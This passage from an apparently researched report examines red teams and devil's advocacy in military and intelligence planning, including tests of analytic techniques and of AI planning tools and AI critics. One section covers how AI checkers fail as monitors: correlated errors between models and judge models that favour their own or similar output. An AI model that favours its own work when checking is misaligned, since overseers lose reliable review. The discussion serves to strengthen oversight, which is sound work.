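In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), the German researchers Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested the same idea with a different method and got a similar result. They asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three in which everyone agreed or one person was in the minority, and told some groups of each kind to use devil's advocacy. People who already agree tend to look for information that supports their choice, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did. The study is a valuable addition to Nemeth's work because the dissenters believed what they said and the participants had jobs.

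In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether groups could find the right answer when each member had only some of the facts. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and no member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did so more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, because they discussed the facts more thoroughly. Israeli intelligence had a similar problem in September 2023, when the case for a warning was divided between the Review Department and Unit 8200.

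Later research therefore supports the claim that real disagreement is better than an assigned role. It gives less support to Nemeth's finding that an assigned role achieves nothing, since Schwenk's meta-analysis found a benefit. The difference may come from the procedures, because planners in the 1986 experiment had to revise their plan until the critics could accept it, while the majority in Nemeth's experiments could read the devil's advocate's comments and carry on. This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies varied the duty to reply on its own. If it is right, requiring planners to answer objections could make up for some of the weakness of assigned dissent, which is a further argument for the written replies that Gerber wants from them.

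The studies also measured different things. A long list of thoughts or creative solutions is useful to someone designing a product, but an intelligence service mainly needs to know whether a neighbouring country will attack. A wider range of ideas helps it only if somebody picks out the correct one.

### Can an institution produce real disagreement?

A director cannot order an officer to disagree sincerely. When a whole directorate believes that the enemy is only conducting an exercise, the only alternative to an assigned critic may be no critic, and Schwenk's results support using one. Supporters of standing offices can add that an office need not rely on people who pretend to disagree, because it can recruit people who already doubt the official view.

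Nemeth's result is a problem for that plan, because asking someone known to believe the argument to play devil's advocate removed the benefit of the belief. But the experimenter had asked that person to argue a particular case in front of the group. The head of the Review Department is supposed to choose what to challenge, so readers can learn something from a decision to object. An office could make this clearer by stating in each paper whether the writers believe the argument or are testing it. In 1974 Graham suggested labelling artificial dissents, but labelling the sincere ones may be more useful.

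The German experiments suggest another approach, which is to find disagreement that already exists, as the researchers did. A service could poll its analysts privately before a discussion. If 3 of 20 analysts think the exercise is cover for an attack, a three-person review team picked at random has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them, while a manager who has seen the answers can make sure to include one. People would have to trust that the poll would not affect their careers. It would also have to reach the right people, since the known dissenters of 2023 worked outside Aman's Research Division.

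In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also praises a compromise used by an investment firm. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm has someone spend several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong and then defend it under questioning. Nemeth calls this close to authentic dissent. The practice resembles the Review Department's formal contrary papers, and days of work would probably produce better arguments than ten minutes of role-play. But Nemeth sees the benefit as mainly for the writers, who come to see the weaknesses in their own choice, whereas the department's officers write for other people, who may not be persuaded.

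### Testing the analysts' techniques

Since the 2004 reforms, American analysts have relied less on human challengers than on structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for avoiding common errors. The best known, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), is also in the British handbook. The analyst uses a table to score how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

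*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how this rule can produce strange results. Five pieces of evidence are scored against two explanations, with +2 meaning highly consistent. The first explanation scores +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2, and the second scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative scores, so it ranks the second explanation higher even though almost no evidence supports it.

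The same researchers tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts during a training course. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session and were told to use it, and the other half used whatever method they liked. Each had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which is called the base rate, and had 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report how the analysts went about it:

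| | Trained in ACH | Free to choose a method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Named the most likely tribe correctly | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough, but no more accurate in any way the researchers could detect. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. (The 100 per cent covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could follow.)

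The base rates explain part of the failure. If all four tribes had been the same size, the 12 facts would have made the Acanda the most likely answer, at 36 per cent, just ahead of the Conda at 33 per cent. But the Acanda made up only 5 per cent of the population and the Conda 30 per cent. Including these base rates raises the Conda to 46 per cent and drops the Acanda to 8 per cent, the lowest of the four. An analyst who weighed every fact correctly but ignored the base rates could therefore pick the least likely tribe. ACH has no step for base rates, and the training seems to have led analysts to ignore them.

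The test was small, and its participants averaged only 14 months' experience. With about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real gain or loss of 20 percentage points. It also covered only one problem, in which every fact was certain. Dhami and colleagues reply that such a problem should be easier to solve with ACH than a real one. That seems right for the arithmetic, but real analysts often struggle to think of the correct explanation at all, and here the researchers supplied all four possible explanations.

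Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement from simple statistics. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged the analysts' answers. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, so it would not have helped Aman in 2023, when most of its analysts were making the same one.

Other tests of structured techniques have had mixed results. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran two experiments with analysts in the intelligence centres of US military theatre commands. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes his study as finding a significant advantage for structured methods. A RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), is more cautious.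 Structured hypothesis testing greatly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in the other. Of these studies, Folker's came closest to a military headquarters, but it tested a technique for analysts, not a red team reviewing a staff's plan.

In a 2004 experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among those without intelligence experience but not among the professionals, who had shown less of it to begin with. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) cites a 2019 test by Martha Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

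Welton Chang and three co-authors, including Mandel, gave two reasons for these disappointing results in a 2018 critique. First, they argued, the techniques treat each bias as something to reduce, without checking which way a particular analyst errs. Warning an analyst who is already too cautious about overconfidence will make their judgments worse. Second, the techniques leave many small choices to the analyst, such as what "consistent" means, and so add random error. Dhami's results support the second point, since only one of the 25 analysts trained in ACH applied the scoring rule consistently. Mandel helped write both the critique and several of the tests, so more trials by other researchers would be welcome.

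### What the agencies check

Artner and colleagues interviewed American intelligence managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, and found that none of their agencies routinely measured whether structured techniques improved their work. They then read 63 recent papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. By their count, 18 showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. One used a Team A/Team B exercise, and they identified none that used devil's advocacy, although Congress had called for alternative analysis a decade earlier.

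RAND judged that the papers that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. But the reviewers knew which papers had used the techniques and did not check which papers' forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers. Artner and colleagues noted research in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in their first opinion, but they still thought it could be useful for judgments the agencies held with high confidence.

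Kristian Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a written record of the reasoning that others can review and learn from. This helps a review office, which has to find out why analysts believe something before it can argue with them. But in the British trial, more than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, so a reviewer who relied on the table would have examined reasoning that the analyst had not followed.

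A record is more useful if it includes a forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that American analysts combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. Agencies that did this and kept the scores could find out which techniques improved accuracy in their own work.

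### What carries over to a standing office

These experiments are better evidence about techniques for assigned dissent than about standing offices, because most participants in the group experiments weren't dealing with rank, promotion or secrecy, and they might never have seen the dissenter again.

Some of these differences could make an assigned role more valuable in a headquarters than in a laboratory. A student who disagrees can say so, but a captain who thinks the general's plan will fail may stay silent unless told to argue against it. The role then gives the captain cover to voice a sincere opinion. Nemeth's experiments could not detect this benefit, because the researchers supplied the dissent in every version.

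Repeated contact probably makes a devil's advocate less effective. Nemeth's participants met one only once, but Betts worries that listeners stop paying attention to someone who objects every time. Secrecy also makes it harder to gain from disagreement. In the hiring experiment, people who disagreed could share everything they knew, but an analyst in Unit 8200 may not be allowed to show a reviewer the report that would settle the matter.

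Nemeth also had to give every dissenter the same arguments to separate the effect of sincerity from that of a better case. But a good office's main contribution may be a better case, based on evidence such as the missile reports Kashi found. Readers can check whether those reports exist even if they consider the reviewer a professional contrarian.

A large headquarters could test its own red team by choosing at random which plans the team reviews. Suppose, as in the British example, that 20 per cent of plans rest on a serious mistake and that a review cuts this to 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 reviewed plans and 200 unreviewed ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 100 plans a year that would take four years, and someone would still have to establish which plans were mistaken. The headquarters could run a quicker but narrower test by counting how often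 planners in each group changed an important assumption before the commander approved the plan.

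## What tests show about AI as planner and as critic

American military staffs have begun to use AI for planning, so red teams will increasingly have to review documents that a language model helped to write. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing battlefield data and managing operations. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that it is now available to every Marine command. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, where Gerber's red team once worked, used Anthropic's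 model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury. Because Maven has many functions, the number of users doesn't show how many plans AI drafts.

Other systems are designed for planning itself. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies AI planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI promises faster planning in an advertisement titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a further claim that an independent research organisation found the work to be of equal or higher quality, but it does not name the organisation or describe the test, so the 36% figure deserves little weight. The French Army has developed its own language model for staff officers, Berthier, according to Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). COA-GPT,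 an American research system from 2024 that drafts courses of action within seconds, was still an experimental testbed in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

### Speed and workable options

The US Air Force has published figures from DASH, a series of experiments in which software teams build planning tools and test them with military crews in a simulated battle. The second experiment, in 2025, dealt with choosing weapons for targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and an official article by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, report its results. The third, in September 2025, dealt with generating whole courses of action, and Henley reports on it in *Human-machine teaming in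 battle management*. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's staff college that involved slower work, more typical of a headquarters. It covered mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone drafts a course of action.

| Trial | People | AI | Quality of the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, weapons for targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, with some subtle errors |
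| DASH 3, courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
| Army staff college, mission analysis | 14 students, about 5 hours | 2 students with AI, 2 hours | 60% equivalent to the human brief |

The gain in speed is too large to be an accident of the test. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the Air Force judged its own experiments and the staff college's article leaves out who rated the two briefs and how. "Equivalent" is also an odd measure, because an AI brief that improved on the students' work would score lower for differing from it.

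DASH 3 compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, on a problem that suited the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, on its limitations. The crews mostly knew air operations, but had to handle a drifting Navy ship and a strange electromagnetic signal, under time pressure, after reading about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. One participant was an airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand and rewritten the narratives so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can execute.

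A reviewer can learn more from the errors in DASH 2 than from the averages. A general on the project said some options would not have worked, for reasons such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, which only someone who knows sensors would notice. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need 100 hours to read 6,000. Seventy per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. A batch of 6,000 contains 1,800 bad options if 70 per cent are valid, and still contains 600 if 90 per cent are.

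In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool in sequence. The first identified what was out there, the second matched forces to it, and the third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team normally needed almost an hour for one task and could do five or six with the tools. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers a later DASH experiment, which also came without published validity figures. Those figures matter more for a chain of tools than for a single tool. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, only 73 per cent of the final products would be free of error.

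### What the drafts leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of AI staff work. Most of its authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning software, but the scores are too low to look like marketing. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a staff would receive. They also wrote a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good mission analysis. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model, GPT-5.6, graded every brief against the requirements.

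The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Models scored 58 per cent on repeating what a single document stated, 49 per cent on combining facts from several documents and 33 per cent on drawing conclusions that no document spelled out. They were good at listing the limits on an operation, but weak at naming the decisions the commander would face and the information needed to make them. Asking a model to reason for longer made no consistent difference.

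About six failures in ten were plain omissions. In one scenario, set around Cuba, a table listed seven governments willing to help. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but wrote only of "willing regional partners". In separate parts of the brief, it listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Nothing in those passages is false, so a reviewer who checks each sentence for errors will pass them.

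Models also made errors of commission, three to five in an average brief by the AI judge's count. A typical one was to treat an unconfirmed report as fact. For example, a plan could treat four days' warning for the reservists as certain when it was only an intelligence officer's guess. But the count is shaky. Four qualified planners regraded a sample that included 22 checks for the most serious kind of mistake. Most of them found it in about 2 cases, while the AI judge found it in 10. Confusing wording explains some of the gap, and the researchers corrected 13 items before the main test.

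It isn't clear how a human staff would have scored, because nobody wrote a human brief for comparison. A team needs a week or more to produce one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both now have successors. Stronger models in the same family usually scored higher, so the newest ones probably leave out less, but nobody has published how much less.

The two smaller Army trials found similar gaps. At the staff college, the AI left risk assessments out of its brief because the students' instructions had not asked for them, and it could not draw maps. The students used models comparable to GPT-4.1, which was already old. Writing for the Modern War Institute, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe a training rotation in which their staff talked through a plan at the map and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft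 order within half an hour. During the rotation, the tools gave units the wrong names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units report crossing), made up control measures that were not in the original order, and miscalculated movement times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume that a well-written paragraph was correct. The rotation was not a controlled test, and the captains can report only the errors that somebody caught.

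### Officers who defer to the draft

A review office has to examine the planners' reasoning as well as the plan, and AI changes how they reason. In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked an AI system for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call this anchoring, because the first proposal set the terms for everything the team considered afterwards. They admit that the evidence is anecdotal. The system ran on GPT-4o, but a better model could make this human error more common, because people may check a system's plans less carefully when it is usually right.

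Some student officers at the Marine Corps's staff college used a language model in four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. They used it most during mission analysis and less later on, and more when working outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer, for example, was keener to consult it when playing a logistics planner. Specialists often learned nothing new from it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) treats this as a lesson in where AI adds value. But people who need the model's help with logistics are also the least able to tell when its logistics are wrong. Using the model most in mission analysis also puts AI text into the plan at the step where an error does the most damage, because all the later steps rely on it.

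### AI as devil's advocate

Laboratory research on AI critics is recent and limited. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had groups make decisions with advice from one AI model while a language model played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate argued against the AI's advice in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Only some versions could hold a conversation.

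The versions that argued against the AI's advice showed some promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Members usually did not find the work much harder, and they preferred a critic that could reply to them. This tentative result suggests that a staff with an AI-written plan should have its critic challenge the plan itself, not only the officers' opinions of it.

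Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, came closer to a military problem by building rank into the groups. Three seniors and one junior discussed each question, with and without a language model that raised counterarguments. The 48 participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its result when the model took part, with the largest gains among the outnumbered members. In the 1986 experiment with human critics, by contrast, the groups that avoided conflict were happier. People may mind an objection less when it doesn't come from a colleague. However, higher satisfaction doesn't show that the groups' conclusions were more accurate, and the seniors in the experiment, unlike military superiors, could not block anyone's promotion.

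Nemeth's results with role-players give reason to doubt AI critics, since everybody knows that an AI critic is following instructions. It can still offer a fact or a calculation that people can check for themselves.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an Army wargame in which staff college students used an AI system as umpire. Three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies to hold them in place, and the umpire ruled that the attackers finished at 75 per cent strength and the defenders at 40 per cent. The students thought this absurdly optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they found that the system was treating air support and artillery as fully effective, while they had assumed, without saying so, that both would do little. They reran the turn with weak air support and artillery, and the attackers finished at 55 per cent.

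The rerun proved only that the outcome depended on the fire support, although the article concludes that it proved the AI's logic sound. It did not show whether the guns and aircraft would really have worked that well, and the students' pessimism may have been right. Still, the system accidentally exposed an assumption that nobody had written down, which is much of what a red team is for.

The 101st Airborne's brigade deliberately used AI as a critic. Its executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and brought them to a staff meeting. The captains think this was the most underrated use of AI in the rotation, but they don't say whether any of the questions changed the plan.

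An AI critic can also miss what the group misses. In another War College exercise, students wrote policy proposals for a crisis with China and left out Taiwan. The AI system did not mention it either, and a human instructor pointed out the gap at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the omission to a basic inability of such models to reason beyond their data. One afternoon with GPT-4o is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Taiwan was certainly in the model's training data, but it was not in the scenario or the students' papers, and the system kept to the material it was given. A newer model, or the same model if asked what was missing, might have done better.

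### When two models make the same mistake

Since nobody can read 6,000 options, a headquarters will be tempted to have a second model check the first. This helps less the more the two models tend to make mistakes on the same items, a problem known as correlated errors.

Suppose an AI-written plan rests on 100 assumptions, 20 of which are false. A second model judges whether each assumption is true, and it also gets 20 wrong. The table shows the results in three cases: the second model's errors are independent of the first's, 12 of its 20 errors fall on the false assumptions, or it makes exactly the same errors as the first.

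| Second model's errors | False assumptions it catches | False assumptions it accepts | Chance that an assumption both accept is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 4 | 6% |
| Partly shared | 8 | 12 | 14% |
| Identical | 0 | 20 | 20% |

All three checkers are 80 per cent accurate, so testing each model's accuracy would not distinguish them. The independent checker reduces the chance that an approved assumption is wrong from 20 per cent to 6, while the identical one approves everything and leaves it at 20 per cent.

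Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, so buying the critic from a different company than the planner should help. But the larger and more accurate models, which a headquarters would presumably want to use, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

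Kim and colleagues studied models that are now at least a year old. *MA-Bench* has newer evidence, from tasks much closer to staff work. Three models from three companies graded the same 216 briefs, and each pair gave the same verdict on 80 to 85 per cent of the items. On kappa, a statistic where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs of models scored between 0.61 and 0.70. Pairs of human planners, on a smaller sample, averaged 0.43. The models agreed less with the planners' majority verdict than with each other, scoring 0.54, 0.43 and 0.34.

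The AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the experts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rightly take the agreement among judges as a sign that the grading is consistent. But a reviewer should be more cautious, because the same pattern would appear if the models shared a misreading of what planners want, or if the planners were inconsistent. With 164 usable verdicts from four people, there is no way to tell whether either explanation is right.

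### Models that prefer their own work

A checking model may also judge text more leniently when it resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often recognise their own writing, and that the better they were at recognising it, the more they favoured it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the finding in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, showing that models acting as judges gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled theirs.

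*MA-Bench* found almost no bias among AI judges towards their own family of models. On a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, no judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03, and most of the measured differences slightly favoured other families.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the latest models still prefer their own output to better work by people. Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

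The two results are compatible. The judges in *MA-Bench* compared models with other models and had to decide whether a brief contained a particular point, which leaves little room for taste. Epoch's finding compares models with people, on work with less detailed requirements. If the level of detail explains the difference, it should be safer to give a checking model a list of specific questions than to ask it which plan is better. A model's preference for its own work over people's matters most when a human red team has written an alternative and someone asks the planning model to compare the two.

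Epoch's researchers study AI and do not plan campaigns, so the percentages may not apply to a planning staff. The reliance on first attempts is still a concern, because Wilcox and Metcalf saw the same fault in their human team. If a model settles on its first idea and officers then anchor on that idea, they would repeat the model's mistake.

### A different prompt or a different source

Changing a model's instructions is easier than changing the model, and it alters the results. In the staff college wargame, a long prompt that listed every friendly action consistently produced outcomes that favoured the friendly side. A second copy of the system, given only the main effort and key tasks, produced results that the students thought were far more realistic. In *MA-Bench*, a stricter grading rule raised the judge's agreement with the planners from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.54. Both findings are modest,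 and the first rests on the opinion of the people running the game. But they suggest that a planning staff should not write the instructions for the model that checks its plan, because the staff could unintentionally bias the result.

Changing a checker's prompt doesn't give it information it lacks. The judge in *MA-Bench* saw the brief and the requirements but not the underlying documents. At the staff college, the agent that compiled the final brief worked only from the other agents' summaries. Such a checker can notice that a plan relies on four days' warning, but it can't discover that the intelligence supports only twelve hours. Although none of these trials tested it, giving the checker separate evidence, such as raw reports that the planning model never read, seems the most promising way to make its errors independent of the planner's.

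### What nobody has tested in a real headquarters

The trials took place in classrooms, exercises and laboratories. No published experiment has given an AI critic and a human red team the same plans from a working headquarters and compared the false assumptions each found. None has tracked whether AI-drafted plans fail more or less often in operations than plans written by people. The DASH crews worked with unclassified approximations of real data, and the 101st Airborne's tools had a reliable connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

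The effect of long use is also unknown, and no one has measured how long a staff would keep reading an AI critic's objections. Chiang's and Lee's participants used an AI critic only briefly, whereas a staff would use one every day. Betts's worry about people who always object applies even more to a language model, which can easily generate fifty objections to every plan.

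## How a review office could examine an AI-generated plan

No military has published an account of a standing office reviewing AI-generated plans. Any procedure for such a review therefore has to be based on proposals, existing rules and invented examples rather than observed practice.

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza anticipated part of the problem in the sixth chapter of their 2023 book, which is about reviewing intelligence in the information age. Kobi Michael's review of the book for INSS, an Israeli research institute, quotes their main concerns. One is "the algorithm as a black box", since a reviewer can't see how it reached its answer. Another is people's increasing trust in quantification and automation. The third is the familiar problem that a tiny office has too much material to review.

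They were writing about intelligence research, but all three worries apply to AI planning tools. If a reviewer asks a language model to explain its plan, it will give fluent reasons, but they may not be what produced the plan. The tools also remove some informal checks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, points out that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check and balance one another. If two officers and a model do the work of a large staff, fewer people can notice a mistake before the plan reaches the review office.

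### Proposals from planners

Gerber argues that AI makes checking assumptions more urgent, because a model can reproduce biases from its training data and produce confident prose based on untested claims. She recommends the same remedies for AI-generated plans as for plans written by people.

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel 2026) describes how planners at US Forces Japan, where Denzel works, used language models to draft competing descriptions of what the headquarters was for. Each description was coherent, but each failed in a different place, usually by making one of the command's roles subordinate to another. The planners concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander keep three separate roles. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated option fails, in a way that others can audit.

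This is the closest thing to a field report, but the planners were examining their own material. Comparing AI options with one another also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

The three captains from the 101st Airborne, writing for the Modern War Institute, recommend that a brigade name a person to validate each type of AI product and track versions before it adopts the tools. Their staff worked out the courses of action without AI and used it to write up the order. A headquarters that works this way has much less need for a special review, but it gives up the speed in generating options that attracted the US Air Force.

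### What the rules require

The main American rule on human control of military AI, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. The Department of Defense, which last revised it in January 2023, summarises it as requiring autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A model that drafts a plan for crossing a river is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

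That may change, because according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update could limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and there is no public sign of a finished version.

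The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would extend Pentagon policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The wording quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine explicitly includes operational planning. The policy would have to set requirements for human involvement and auditability. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository would both help a reviewer, but the final law may not include them. An earlier law, summarised in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a framework for assessing AI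 models, though a model that passes can still write a bad plan.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers software for developing courses of action. It requires any product made with AI to be labelled as such. It also recommends a more useful step, though only as good practice. When AI advises an operator, the staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from, so that people can judge how much influence the AI is having.

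The directive's own foreword shows how little a reviewer can learn from a label. It carries a note that people and AI produced it together, but the note omits which model they used, what they asked it and which sentences it wrote. The Ministry also exempts common office assistants when their output is low-risk, so someone must judge whether the exemption covers a paragraph drafted with one and pasted into a plan.

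NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls closely aligned with its own. A NATO board is also developing a certification standard. Allies still word their AI policies differently, and Australia's coalition partners use three formulations, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. These differences could complicate the review of a plan that several countries' staffs and models wrote together.

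These rules mostly require that a system be fit for use and that a human be responsible for it. Both requirements are necessary, but a plan that meets them can still depend on an out-of-date map. None of the rules requires someone independent to argue against an AI-written plan, or the commander to answer those arguments.

### Should the reviewers use AI?

A small review office has good reason to use the same AI tools as the planners, since they could help a few people do more work. The Jerusalem Post article on a national oversight body for Israel argues that only AI and large-scale data analysis would let reviewers find intelligence that others had missed. The staff college trial described by Small Wars Journal, in which two students used AI to do much of the work of 14, makes a two-person office seem more workable. The 101st Airborne's captains also include red teaming among the tasks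 for which brigades should use AI aggressively.

The objection to using a second model to review the plan is that the office would bring in the same errors it is supposed to catch, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns of a decision process that becomes "self-referential", reinforcing its own assumptions and spreading error. The warning is about increasingly autonomous systems, but a headquarters where one model approves another's plans would have the same weakness.

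Whether a review office should use AI to examine a plan depends largely on how quickly a person can check the AI's answer. A model can search 300 pages for every mention of a river's width, and a reviewer can confirm each one in seconds. But to check a model's assessment that the plan is sound, the reviewer would have to redo the whole review. AI is therefore suitable for searching and comparing, but people should make the judgments.

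Some calculations are better left to tools other than generative AI. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a generative AI system for military use, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but a reviewer can check a march table with a map and a spreadsheet instead of relying on a model.

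*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that legal, ethical and policy limits work better as part of the system than as occasional external review. This is persuasive for limits that designers can specify in advance, such as a rule that stops a tool from proposing a bridge longer than any the unit owns. But that rule would not catch an error in the tool's figure for the width of the river.

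### Access, independence and influence

When AI writes a plan, some of the reasoning that colleagues would have heard in a meeting takes place between one planner and a machine, so access has to include a record of it:

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the planners' question ruled out some answers |
| Sources retrieved | Which reports the model used, and which it never saw |
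| Model version and settings | Whether running the tool again is a fair comparison |
| Discarded options | What the planners rejected before anyone senior saw it |
| Human edits | Whether somebody removed a caveat or changed a number |

The system has to save these records automatically, because planners will not remember a prompt from two days earlier. A vendor may object that some of the information is confidential. The British directive allows for this, but where full visibility isn't possible, it calls for another way to gain sufficient understanding. The contract is the best place to settle the matter, before the headquarters depends on the tool.

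A planner who knows that critics will read every logged prompt may avoid asking naive questions, or may ask them on a tool that keeps no record. Giving the logs only to the review office, and not to the officers who evaluate the planners, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

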